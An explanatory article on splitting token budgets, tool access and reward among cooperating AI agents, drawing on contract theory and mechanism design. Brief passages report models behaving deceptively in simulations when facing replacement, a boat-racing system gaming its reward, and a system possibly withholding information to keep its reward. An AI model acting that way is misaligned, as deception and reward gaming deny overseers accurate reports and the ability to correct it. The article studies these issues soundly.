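# Dividing compute, tools and reward among cooperating AI agents by rules fixed in advance

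## What is divided, among whom, and what a rule set in advance means

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task. Each agent is a program that chooses its own actions, such as calling a language model or running a tool, to pursue an objective someone has assigned it. The agents usually share a limited supply of computing capacity and tool access, and in some systems they also share a reward for the finished work. One way to divide these is to write a rule, before the work starts, that sets each agent's share in every situation the rule's author can foresee. Economists have studied such rules among people and firms for decades in mechanism design and contract theory, and researchers now apply both fields to AI agents.

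Suppose a company sets three agents to build a web shop. One writes the server code, another writes the pages that customers see, and a third looks for faults in both. All three draw tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, from one prepaid pool. They also share one browser session for trying out the shop. The company pays a fixed sum if the shop passes its tests and nothing if it fails. Every token the fault-finder uses leaves fewer for writing code, only one agent can click through the shop at a time, and nobody can tell from a passed test how much each agent contributed.

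Real projects already look much like this, except that the agents are not paid. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how, in early 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude, his employer Anthropic's language model, write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux system.

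### Compute, tools and reward

Compute is the easiest of the three goods to divide. An equal split of Carlini's total would have given each agent 125 million tokens to read and 8.75 million to write, and any other split would have been just as easy to state. Providers bill by the token, so the price of a job is a plain sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

cost = Σ (p_in · n_in + p_out · n_out) + Σ c_j

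where the first sum runs over the model calls, with a price p and a token count n for input and for output, and the second adds the charge c_j for each tool call. Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page from the software company, describes a ceiling on money, tokens or working time that counts the spending of every agent in a run and stops the run when they cross it.

The meter measures use, though, and use can be worthless. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the token as a currency but notes that tokens differ a good deal in how much useful information they carry. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (*HiveMind*, 2026) started 11 coding agents on one API key, the credential a provider uses to recognise and bill a customer. Three agents failed when their connections broke, each after using about 45,000 tokens, so the meter counted about 135,000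 tokens that produced nothing.

With tools, by contrast, an agent's share is mostly a time slot or a place in a queue. Some tools, such as a browser session, work for only one agent at a time. In the forum thread *Agents use the same browser tab, which creates a conflict*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, reported that two agents spent a long time switching the same tab back and forth between two pages. The reply called this a known limitation and suggested that the agents take turns. Other tools accept many users but limit the rate of use. The default settings in *HiveMind* for Anthropic's models are based on a limit of 50 requests a minute and five connections at once, however many agents share the key.

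Reward is harder to define because the word has three meanings in work on AI agents. A rule for dividing one kind of reward may have no effect when applied to the others.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, reward is a number that a designer's program computes from the agent's behaviour. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that behaviour with high reward becomes more frequent. Dividing a joint reward here means choosing the number each learning agent receives after a joint success. Once a company deploys the model with its parameters frozen, a larger share of this reward no longer affects the model's behaviour.

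Reward can also mean money, which goes to the agent's owner. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that nobody has yet built the identity and registration systems that would let an agent hold assets or answer for a contract in its own name. Money therefore affects an agent indirectly, when an owner who earns more from one way of working retrains, reconfigures or replaces the agent so that it works that way.

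Lastly, a developer can name a score in the prompt, such as by telling each agent that it earns ten points for every test its code passes. No parameters change and nobody is paid, so the score matters only to the extent that the model follows the instruction.

### When agents' interests diverge

An agent's interest here means whatever quantity its training, its instructions or its owner's adjustments push its behaviour to increase. The word implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings.

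The most obvious reason agents' interests diverge is that they have different owners. If the company hires its fault-finder from one supplier and its page-writer from another, each supplier pays for its own agent's tokens and gains when the other agent does the expensive work. Interests can also diverge within one firm if agents are trained on separate rewards. Training that rewards only completed features pushes a model to use up tokens that the fault-finder needs. An operator can even create a conflict between copies of the same model with one line in a prompt telling each to maximise its own score.

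With one operator and one objective, no agent gains from another's loss, so dividing the pool is only an optimisation problem. The operator looks for the allocation with the best expected result net of cost, and the agents follow it. This can still be hard, and a better payment rule would not have helped in either of the following cases. Carlini's agents shared an objective and had no private scores, but they stalled on the Linux kernel because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. He solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel with an established compiler and only the remaining files with the new one, so that different agents found different bugs. Agyemang and colleagues also blame coordination for their three failures. They claim that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all 11, though they infer this from a single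 incident.

Researchers disagree about how safely an operator can assume that its agents share an objective. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers could in principle give AI agents reward functions that prevent shirking, which would make monitoring unnecessary. But they doubt that designers can do this reliably, since no reward specification covers every case and nobody can be sure what a trained agent optimises. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, go further and argue that goals can conflict even between a supervisor model and the sub-agents it directs. Part of their evidence comes from simulations in which models faced replacement and behaved deceptively. The simulations show that a conflict can arise inside one operator's system, but they are weak evidence that an ordinary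 coding agent skimps on its share of the testing. For most teams with one operator, the optimisation view seems the sensible place to start.

### What a rule can depend on

The *principal* is the person, organisation or orchestrating system that needs the task done and sets or provides the shares. Carlini was the principal of his 16 agents and used no orchestrating agent. In the systems that Rauba and colleagues describe, a supervisor model assigns the subtasks and is the principal.

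A *state* is everything about the situation that a rule may depend on, such as the difficulty of the task, the remaining budget or a test result. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose chance of success varies with a state that the principal observes and the agents do not. A *state-contingent rule* sets the shares for each possible state before work begins. A *contract* is a state-contingent rule about payments or transfers of reward, and it binds the parties once it is in force.

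Whoever enforces the rule must be able to observe the relevant facts reliably enough, and economists call such facts *contractible*. Token counts and failed tests are contractible, but the fact that the old code was unusually confusing generally is not, even if every agent on the project found it so. This distinction also affects computation. Dütting and colleagues cite a result by Castiglioni and Chen for a principal with one agent, where the principal chooses both the payments and how much to disclose about the state. An algorithm can get as close as desired to the best combination in reasonable time if payments can depend on the state, but this is intractable under standard assumptions if they cannot.

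Two kinds of ignorance make the principal's problem hard. Under *hidden action*, or moral hazard, others cannot observe how much effort one party makes, for example whether the fault-finder reads the code closely or skims it. Under *hidden information*, or adverse selection, an agent has relevant information that the rule-setter lacks, such as how many tokens its part of the job needs.

For the purposes of the rule, a sub-agent's action is hidden if nobody has the resources to check the log, even when the operator can record every token. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a principal can collect intermediate outputs, but argue that checking them takes substantial resources. The supervisor may never read the material in a sub-agent's context window (the text that a model can take in at once), and a model's explanation of its reasoning may be a reconstruction after the fact.

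*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) distinguishes mechanism design from contract theory. Mechanism design studies how to allocate resources and set payments when agents have private information, such as how to split the web shop's token pool according to what the agents report they need. Contract theory studies how to motivate effort that the principal cannot see, such as how to split the company's payment so that the fault-finder does search. A real team may well face both problems at once.

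### Two agents and one fault

In a simple example, two agents search for a fault in a program. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Each agent either works or does not, and one that works gives up *c*, in tokens from its own allowance or in other reward. If finding the fault is worth $100, a *c* of 0.2 is $20 worth of tokens.

| Who works | Chance of success | Expected joint reward minus costs |
|---|---|---|
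| Neither agent | 0 | 0 |
| One agent | 0.5 | 0.5 − *c* |
| Both agents | 0.8 | 0.8 − 2*c* |

The second searcher adds less than the first because the searches overlap. If the two searches were independent and each had a 0.5 chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 0.75, as in a very similar example of Feldman's. The probability here is 0.8 because the agents avoid a little of the duplication.

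The model behind the table comes from *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022), in which a function *f* assigns each set *S* of working agents a probability of success, *f*(*S*). *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) uses the same model and defines an agent's marginal contribution as *f*(*S*) minus the value of *f* for the same team without that agent. Each agent in the example contributes 0.3 if the other works and 0.5 if the other does not, so there is more than one way to calculate what each deserves.

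If one operator owned both agents, the last column would show it the best plan. Both should work if *c* is below 0.3, one if *c* is between 0.3 and 0.5, and neither if *c* is higher. At *c* = 0.2, two workers yield 0.4 and one yields 0.3. But suppose the agents have separate owners who split the reward equally. If one agent is already working, the other would raise its own expected reward by only 0.15 at a cost of 0.2, so its owner does better if it stays idle. The principal sees only whether the fault turned up, and when effort is hidden in this way, no division of the whole reward solves the problem in every case. Metering tokens does not help much either, since an agent can spend them rereading a file it has already checked.

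### Why the rule comes first

In *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), as is usual, the principal commits to a contract before the agents choose their actions. Payments can depend on the outcome but not on effort. The order matters because each agent exerts effort before it receives its share.

Suppose one searcher with *c* = 0.2 is promised a share of 0.6 on success. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which exceeds its cost by 0.1, and the principal's expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the principal instead chooses the share after the agent has found the fault, the tokens have already been spent, so a principal that considers only its own gain from this one job pays nothing. An owner who foresees this keeps the agent away, and both sides lose their expected gains. Training can discourage the work even without foresight, because if episodes keep ending without reward for the agent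 that did the early work, the updates make that work rarer.

Committing to a rule in advance makes it harder to adapt to new circumstances. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying a reward to writing an incomplete contract, because nobody can list every contingency beforehand. If tangled code raises the cost of the search to 0.35, the promised share no longer covers it, although the search is still worth making, since 0.5 − 0.35 is positive. A principal that waited to set the share could raise it, but could also set it to zero. Writing the adjustment into the rule beforehand, for states that are contractible, keeps some flexibility and prevents the principal from withholding the share.

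## Rules that depend on what happens

A rule can include the adjustment for tangled code from the start. Suppose a program scores the code's complexity and classifies it as "ordinary" or "tangled". A searcher that finds the fault receives 0.6 of the reward in ordinary code and 0.8 in tangled code, and one that finds nothing receives nothing. If a searcher has a 0.5 chance of finding the fault in tangled code, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, enough to cover a cost of 0.35.

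In general, let *S* be the set of possible states and *A* the set of joint actions, where a joint action lists what every agent does. A state-contingent rule for *n* agents is a function

r : S × A → ℝⁿ

whose component r_i(s, a) is the amount that agent *i* receives in state *s* after joint action *a*. If the enforcer cannot observe actions, the rule can use only the state, and the function becomes r : S → ℝⁿ. The amounts also have to add up. Shares of a token pool cannot be negative or exceed the pool in total, shares of a joint reward sum to 1 under budget balance, and transfers of reward between agents sum to 0.

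An enforcer can apply the rule only if the rule assigns the same amounts in any two situations the enforcer can't tell apart. How much this restricts the rule depends on the kind of fact it uses.

| The rule depends on | Example from the web shop | What the enforcer must observe |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event | If the provider halves its rate limit, the fault-finder gives up its reserved connections | The event, from a source that no agent controls |
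| The team's outcome | The agents share the fee if the shop passes its tests | The result, from tests that no agent can edit |
| A measurement of one agent | The page-writer loses its remaining tokens after ten failed builds | The quantity, recorded separately for each agent |
| An agent's own report | The server-writer receives the tokens it asks for, up to a cap | The report, whether or not it is true |

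A rule that depends on outside events cannot use them to motivate agents, because no agent influences them, but it keeps the shares sensible when circumstances change. The team's outcome does depend on effort, but it doesn't show which agents made that effort. Measuring each agent helps with this if the operator keeps separate records for agents that share an API key. Agents' own reports are the easiest facts to collect and the easiest to fake, so a rule that relies on them has to ensure that agents gain nothing by lying.

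### Contracts that transfer reward

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) asked what binding rules can achieve among learning agents that each pursue their own reward. They started from a Markov game, in which every agent acts and receives a reward at each step, and the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. Some Markov games are social dilemmas, in which an agent can raise its own reward by acting in a way that lowers the agents' total reward.

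The researchers add a negotiation before play begins. One agent proposes a contract θ, a function that assigns each agent *i* a transfer θ_i(s, a) for every state and joint action. The transfers always sum to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. Each other agent accepts or refuses. If all accept, agent *i*'s reward becomes R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a), where R_i is its original reward. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game.

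Such a contract is easy to enforce during training because the program that computes the rewards can subtract an amount from one agent's reward and add it to another's. If the payments are in real money, enforcing the contract requires an escrow account or a payment system that all the owners trust.

### A lone defector pays

Suppose two agents, A and B, each decide whether to test their own code before merging it into the shop. An agent cooperates if it tests its code and defects if it skips the tests, which saves it tokens but leaves the other agent to deal with the faults. In the table, A's reward comes first in each pair.

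| Choices | No contract | A lone defector pays 1.5 | A contract that favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Only B cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by defecting whatever B does (3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

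Now suppose both agents accept a contract under which an agent that defects alone pays the cooperator 1.5. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is now the dominant action, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents accept the contract because it raises the payoff each can expect from 1 to 2, and since both then cooperate, neither pays the penalty.

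Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. A penalty of 0.8 would be too small, since a lone defector would keep 2.2. Christoffersen and colleagues use the same example with 3 subtracted from every reward, which doesn't change these comparisons.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

The result extends to games with more than two agents and more than one move. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents observe the game fully and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with negotiation is socially optimal, meaning that it maximises the agents' total expected reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own plan alone, at any point the game could reach, even if play never reaches that point.

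This outline of the proof considers the proposer's choice. Let W* be the largest possible total, and let d_i be what agent *i* expects if the negotiation fails.

1. The proposer can write a contract that names the best joint action in every state and makes any agent that departs from it pay the others a fine. If the fine exceeds anything an agent could gain by departing, all of them comply.
2. It can add fixed transfers that leave each of the other agents with d_i plus a tiny amount. They gain by accepting, so they accept. The proposer keeps nearly W* minus the sum of the others' d_i.
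3. Suppose some equilibrium produced a smaller total W. The others would still get at least d_i each, since they could have refused, so the proposer would get at most W minus the same sum. It could do better by proposing the contract from the first two steps. An equilibrium with a total below W* therefore cannot exist.

Each condition is needed for a step of this argument. The fine works only if the enforcer can tell who departed from the plan, so the proof fails if effort is hidden. Payment has to be automatic, or an agent could accept a contract and then not pay. The set of contracts must be "rich enough", meaning that it includes fines large enough to deter and transfers precise enough to compensate. In the testing example, the defector can pay the fine from the 3 it has just earned, but in other games the fine may exceed everything the agent owns.

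The second step also leaves the other agents with barely more than they would have had without a contract, and the proposer takes the rest of the gain. The last column of the table shows such a contract. B pays A 1 when both cooperate and 2.5 when B defects alone, while A pays B 1.5 when A defects alone. Cooperating is still dominant for both agents and the total is still 4, but A gets 3 and B gets 1, which is what B would have had if both had defected. B loses nothing by accepting, and a tiny addition to its payoff would make accepting better than refusing.

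The theorem guarantees a large total reward but lets whoever holds the right to propose a contract decide how to divide it. If separate companies own the agents, that right is worth money. Choosing the proposer at random would give each agent an expected reward of 2 before the draw. A principal could also allow only contracts that treat the agents alike, such as the plain penalty of 1.5, without reducing the total reward in this game. It is less clear what treating agents alike would mean when they differ in cost or skill.

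### Promises made without consent

An agent might skip negotiation and promise the other a payment for cooperating. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied players who announce binding promises at the same time and then play the game. Every player knows all the payoffs, promises cost nothing to write, and a court can observe every action. Jackson and Wilkie found that the results are not always efficient, although economists often expect efficiency under such conditions. The 2005 journal version keeps this finding.

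In one example, two players can each pay 5 to contribute a unit of a good they both enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second adds 3. A player who contributes alone therefore gets 4 − 5 = −1, and if both contribute, each gets 7 − 5 = 2.

| Choices | No promises | Each promises 2 if the other contributes | A promises 1.1 per contribution instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
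| Only A contributes | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only B contributes | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither contributes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by holding back, so joint contribution becomes an equilibrium. But if B keeps its promise of 2, A can do better by instead offering B 1.1 for every contribution either of them makes, including A's own. Having to pay B for its own contribution commits A to not contributing. B then contributes alone, because it ends with 0.1 rather than nothing. A ends with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. B could gain by changing its promise in the same way, so the efficient pair of promises is not stable. In this example, the players choose their promises at random in every equilibrium, and every equilibrium is inefficient.

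The failure depends on the payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie compute what each player could secure if it alone could make promises, and call this the solo payoff. The solo payoff here is 3, because a player can defect for 4 and pay the other about 1 to contribute. Two players cannot both get 3 out of a total of 4. In the testing example, A could defect for 3 and pay B about 1 to cooperate. That leaves A with about 2, which is no more than it gets when both cooperate. Unilateral promises can therefore sustain cooperation there, even though both games are prisoner's dilemmas.

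A shared token pool is more likely to be one of the inefficient cases. Jackson and Wilkie find that inefficiency is pervasive when two players draw on a common resource, because each wants to pay the other to use little while using a lot itself.

A contract that both players must accept solves the contribution game. If a lone defector pays 2.5, each player does better by contributing whatever the other does, getting 2 rather than 1.5 if the other contributes and 1.5 rather than 0 if the other defects. After signing, though, one player could still promise the other something that undoes the contract. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that a clause excluding all other contracts between the parties would help. The formal-contracts model has this protection because it allows no side deals once play starts.

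Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players, unilateral promises can support any outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. A player can commit itself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if it misbehaves. If there are only two players, the other can cancel that commitment by promising M back, but in a group of three, a player would have to return 2M to cancel it and would receive only M. Two agents can get the same effect by leaving a deposit with a third party that takes no other part in the game.

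This result is weaker than the formal-contracts theorem because it shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out bad ones. Jackson and Wilkie argue that the timing of offers matters little as long as players can respond to each other, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that offers made in turn preserve a certain kind of efficient equilibrium more often than simultaneous offers do.

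### Training agents to use contracts

The theorem applies to agents that foresee the consequences of every contract. Agents in training start out acting almost at random. If an agent accepts a good contract before it has learned to act under it, it may do badly, learn to refuse the contract and never find out what it was worth. Christoffersen and colleagues developed Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation (MOCA) to address this problem. The agents first practise the game under randomly drawn contracts until they can act sensibly under any of them. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

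The researchers tested this on single-move dilemmas and on simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared natural resource. With contracts, the agents earned more total reward than separately trained agents did without them, but the paper only plots the totals as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

The researchers also chose the form of the contracts. In the pollution game, for example, the others paid an agent for each piece of waste it cleaned up, and the agents only had to settle the amount. The experiments show that small learning agents can find a useful setting for a rule once a person has worked out its form. They are weaker evidence that agents would invent the rule themselves, and none of them used language models.

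*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to games that agents observe only in part. It proves that a richer set of contracts still leads to higher welfare in these games, but not that the agents reach the optimum. A richer set takes longer to explore in training, so the designer has to weigh the quality of the best contract in the set against the chance that the agents will find it.

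### States the rule leaves out

Every result so far assumes that somebody can write down the right transfer for each state. Economists call an agreement that specifies all of these transfers a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people can rarely write one, and that designers of reward functions fail for much the same reasons. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, working out and drafting a term for each one often takes more effort than the term is worth, and some facts cannot be written into an enforceable contract. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, for instance when raising a contingency would reveal something they want to keep private.

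A rule can be incomplete even if it always produces an answer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably did not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop. Such gaps are harder to notice in software. If the test server is down, a program that rewards agents for passed tests will record no pass and give no reward, with no error message to show that the rule's author never considered this case.

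Their evidence that reward functions have the same trouble includes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The wider argument is an analogy with human contracts, and no experiment supports it. It seems strongest for open-ended work such as building a shop, and weaker for a rule that only divides a token pool by a few metered quantities.

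In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) define incompleteness formally. They divide the possible states into cells, and a rule can respond to the cell but not to differences inside it. Suppose the web shop's rule can detect only that the checkout test failed. The server-writer should get more tokens if the cause is a fault in the server code, but everyone should stop spending if it is an outage at the payment provider, so no single response is right for both. Huang and colleagues call a cell incontractible if no joint action is best in all of its states.

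Huang and colleagues then prove that if the agents are self-interested, every rule available to the designer leaves a positive expected loss. Their proof assumes that under every such rule there are states in which no best joint action is an equilibrium. The conclusion follows almost at once from that assumption, so the theorem's importance depends on how often the assumption holds. They accept that the assumption fails when everything relevant is contractible, or when a rule can attach unlimited transfers to the right outcome. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the formal-contracts theorem, which assumes full observation and large fines.

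Treating different states as one can make a rule worse even when the same action is best in all of them. In the fault-search example, one job in five might have tangled code, while the rule does not distinguish those jobs from the rest. Searching is worthwhile whether or not the code is tangled.

| Searcher's share on success | Code that gets searched | Principal's expected gain per job |
|---|---|---|
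| 0.6 for ordinary code, 0.8 for tangled | All | 0.18 |
| 0.6 always | Ordinary only | 0.16 |
| 0.8 always | All | 0.10 |

If the rule must use one share for all jobs, a share of 0.8 would get every job searched, but a principal choosing between 0.6 and 0.8 prefers 0.6, which leaves the tangled jobs unsearched. Searching a tangled job would have been worth 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, so the loss averages 0.03 per job across all jobs.

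Huang and colleagues conclude that better rules are not enough and that designers should build agents that value the welfare of others. In their model, an agent adds λ times the group's total reward to its own reward. In the testing example, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the total by 1, so any λ above 1 makes it cooperate without a contract. An operator that controls every agent can get a similar effect by giving them one shared objective. Making agents value others' welfare is riskier when they belong to different companies, because a selfish agent can exploit a generous one. Huang and colleagues say the agents would need some way to verify each other's motives.

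### Defaults, arbitration and renegotiation

Since gaps are unavoidable, whoever writes a rule must decide in advance how to fill them. The simplest way is a default clause, which applies when no other clause does. It might send unassigned tokens to a reserve, or pause the work if the test server doesn't respond. The agents know beforehand what will happen, and nobody has to make a judgment. But a default will be wrong in some of the cases it covers, and an agent that benefits from it may try to cause those cases.

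Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts with terms the parties never wrote, such as the understanding that nobody has to pay for rotten peas. They propose research on AI systems that could infer such terms. Until agents do this reliably, whoever writes a rule has to spell out more of what a human contractor would take for granted.

Under arbitration, a third party decides cases the rules don't cover, later and with better information. The arbiter could be a person at the operating company or a separate model with access to the logs. This partly relaxes the limit on what an agreement can depend on, because an arbiter can read a long log in the few disputed cases even if reading every log would be impractical. Fixing the arbiter, the admissible evidence and the possible remedies in advance still helps. Otherwise the parties will fight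 over those too, and agents may put effort into looking diligent in the logs.

Renegotiation lets the parties write new terms once they know more. It suits changes that nobody could have described beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete because they plan to renegotiate it. The drawback is that agents act differently when they expect to renegotiate.

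An agent that has to spend effort before bargaining starts may hold back because it expects to get only part of the gain, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose the fault-finder's owner can spend 0.2 on a testing tool that raises the joint reward by 0.3 and is useless anywhere else. A rule that gives the owner 0.25 for the tool makes it worth building. If the rule does not cover the tool, and the owner expects to bargain later and get half the gain, it expects only 0.15 and does not build the tool.

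Renegotiation also weakens penalties that hurt both sides. Suppose a rule bars an agent from the rest of the project if it skips its tests. If the agent skips them and is barred, it loses its remaining reward and the company loses a useful worker. Both would gain by waiving the penalty, and an agent that expects a waiver has less reason to test. Renegotiation is less likely to undo a penalty that only transfers reward from one agent to another. If A has defected alone and owes B 1.5, B would lose 1.5 by waiving the debt, so B will not agree to it.

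An agent that expects new terms may also try to influence them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that an advanced system that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to keep the old one. Conversely, agents may leave a bad contract in place. When Huang and colleagues let language-model agents write their own contracts, the agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the current contract was provably inefficient.

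A reasonable compromise is to let the parties change the terms for work that has not begun, if everyone consents, and to keep the shares for finished work fixed. If the code turns out to be tangled, the searcher's share can rise before the search starts, but nobody can cut it after the searcher has found the fault. The hold-up problem remains, because the owner of the testing tool must still build it before the parties agree on a price. If the rule's author can foresee that kind of investment, a clause that pays for it is worth drafting.

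## Compute and tool budgets set by a planner

Consent and renegotiation matter much less when one operator owns every agent and sets every budget, but the operator still has to decide how large each budget should be. This section covers only agents that have no reason to misstate their needs, since other agents require different rules.

Suppose three agents each work on one part of the web shop, and let v_i(x_i) be the value of agent *i*'s part if the agent uses x_i tokens. With *B* tokens in the pool, the operator wants to

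maximise v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + v_3(x_3), subject to x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≤ B

If the page-writer's last token adds more value than the server-writer's, moving a token from the server-writer to the page-writer raises the total. The operator can keep moving tokens until the last one adds the same value for both. At the best split, v_i′(x_i) = λ for every agent that receives tokens, where v_i′ is the value of one more token and λ is the same for all of them. An agent whose first token would add less than λ gets none. λ is also the most the operator should pay to add one token to the pool.

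Suppose three agents get values of √x, 2√x and 3√x from x tokens, and the pool holds 14,000 tokens. One more token for an agent with weight *w* adds w/(2√x). Setting this equal to λ gives x = w²/(4λ²), so the agents receive tokens in proportion to the squares of their weights. They get 1,000, 4,000 and 9,000 tokens.

| Rule for the split | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
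| Equal value of the last token | 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 443 |
| In proportion to the weights | 2,333 | 4,667 | 7,000 | 436 |
| Equal shares | 4,667 | 4,667 | 4,667 | 410 |
| Everything to the agent with weight 3 | 0 | 0 | 14,000 | 355 |

In the best split, each agent's last token adds about 0.016 to the total. Under equal shares, the last token given to the agent with weight 3 adds three times as much as the last token given to the agent with weight 1. However, the total changes fairly little near the best split. Splitting tokens in proportion to the weights gives a total less than 2% below the maximum, so rough estimates of value are often good enough.

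The rule relies on diminishing returns. If a tester needs 5,000 tokens to start the shop and click through it once, the first 4,999 achieve nothing, and an operator who moves one token at a time will never discover that the tester should have 6,000. In that case the operator has to compare whole plans, with and without the tester.

### A reserve for failed tests

The split can also depend on what happens during the run. Suppose the agent with weight 3 repairs faults, so it has useful work only if the other two agents' code fails a test. The operator gives those two agents 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and holds back 9,000. If the test fails, the repairer gets the reserve and the total value is 443, as before. If the test passes, the first two agents get the reserve for further improvements, which brings them to 2,800 and 11,200 tokens and the total value to 265.

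If the test fails half the time, this clause yields 354 on average. The best split that ignores the test gives the agents about 1,900, 7,700 and 4,300 tokens and yields only 319, because the repairer's tokens go unused whenever the code passes. Holding tokens back does not reduce the yield in this example, since neither of the first two agents starts with more than it should end with, whether the test passes or fails. It would reduce the yield if tokens were more useful early than late, for instance because a deadline was close.

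### Budgets inside budgets

Operators have practical reasons to write such limits down. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, leaving their owners with a $47,000 bill. Their framework uses seven components to describe a bounded piece of work.

| Component | What it fixes | Example from the web shop |
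|---|---|---|
| Input, *I* | What the agent receives | The page designs |
| Output, *O* | The form of the result and its minimum quality | Working pages in the agreed format |
| Skills, *S* | The tools the agent may use | The editor and the browser, but not the payment system |
| Resources, *R* | A limit for each resource | 40,000 tokens and 6 web searches |
| Time, *T* | A start and a maximum duration | One hour from activation |
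| Success criteria, Φ | Weighted conditions and the score they must reach | Pages load (0.6) and links work (0.4), with a pass mark of 1 |
| Termination conditions, Ψ | Events that end the work regardless of success | A used-up budget or a cancellation |

Despite the name, an Agent Contract pays nobody and covers only resources and permissions.

Activating an Agent Contract reserves the resources and starts a monitor. The contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. If the agent reaches its limit for any one resource, the monitor stops it, even if it has plenty of the others left. Ye and Tan see no use in punishing an agent that will cease to exist after the task, so they record the violation and attribute it to how the orchestrator allocated the budget.

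An agent can hire sub-agents out of its own budget, subject to what Ye and Tan call a conservation law. For each resource, the budgets b_j that an agent hands out must satisfy

Σ b_j ≤ B

where *B* is the agent's own budget. An orchestrator with 100,000 tokens that gives one worker 40,000 has 60,000 left for everyone else, itself included. The worker can in turn delegate at most 40,000. Since the law applies at every level, budgets at the bottom of a long chain cannot add up to more than the budget at the top.

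Ye and Tan propose dividing the initial budget equally, in proportion to estimated complexity, or by negotiation with a coordinator. They also suggest keeping 10–15% in a shared reserve and adding to it whatever finished agents leave unused. If the orchestrator holds back 10,000 tokens and gives three workers 30,000 each, and the first finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 raise the reserve to 22,000, which is available to any worker that runs short. None of the three ways of dividing the budget aims to make the last token equally valuable to every agent, although the shared reserve later corrects some of the mistakes.

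The conservation law applies to the budgets the orchestrator hands out, but agents can still use more than they were given. A provider reports a model call's token count only after the call has finished. An agent with 1,000 tokens left can therefore start a call that uses 17,000, and the monitor can only block the next one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. If several agents have calls in progress at once, each can exceed its budget.

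Ye and Tan ran four experiments, all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes code and another reviews it, 70 problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, against no token limit and 6 rounds | Mean use of 3,461 tokens against 34,606; success in 52.9% of cases against 60.0% |
| Three agents research and write up a topic, 50 topics | Token budgets and limits on each tool, against no limits | No delegated budgets above the parent's; standard deviation of quality 1.75 against 9.07 |
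| One agent solves logic puzzles, 50 puzzles | Three settings with 30, 60 and 90 seconds and increasing reasoning effort | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| One agent writes crisis messages, 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality |

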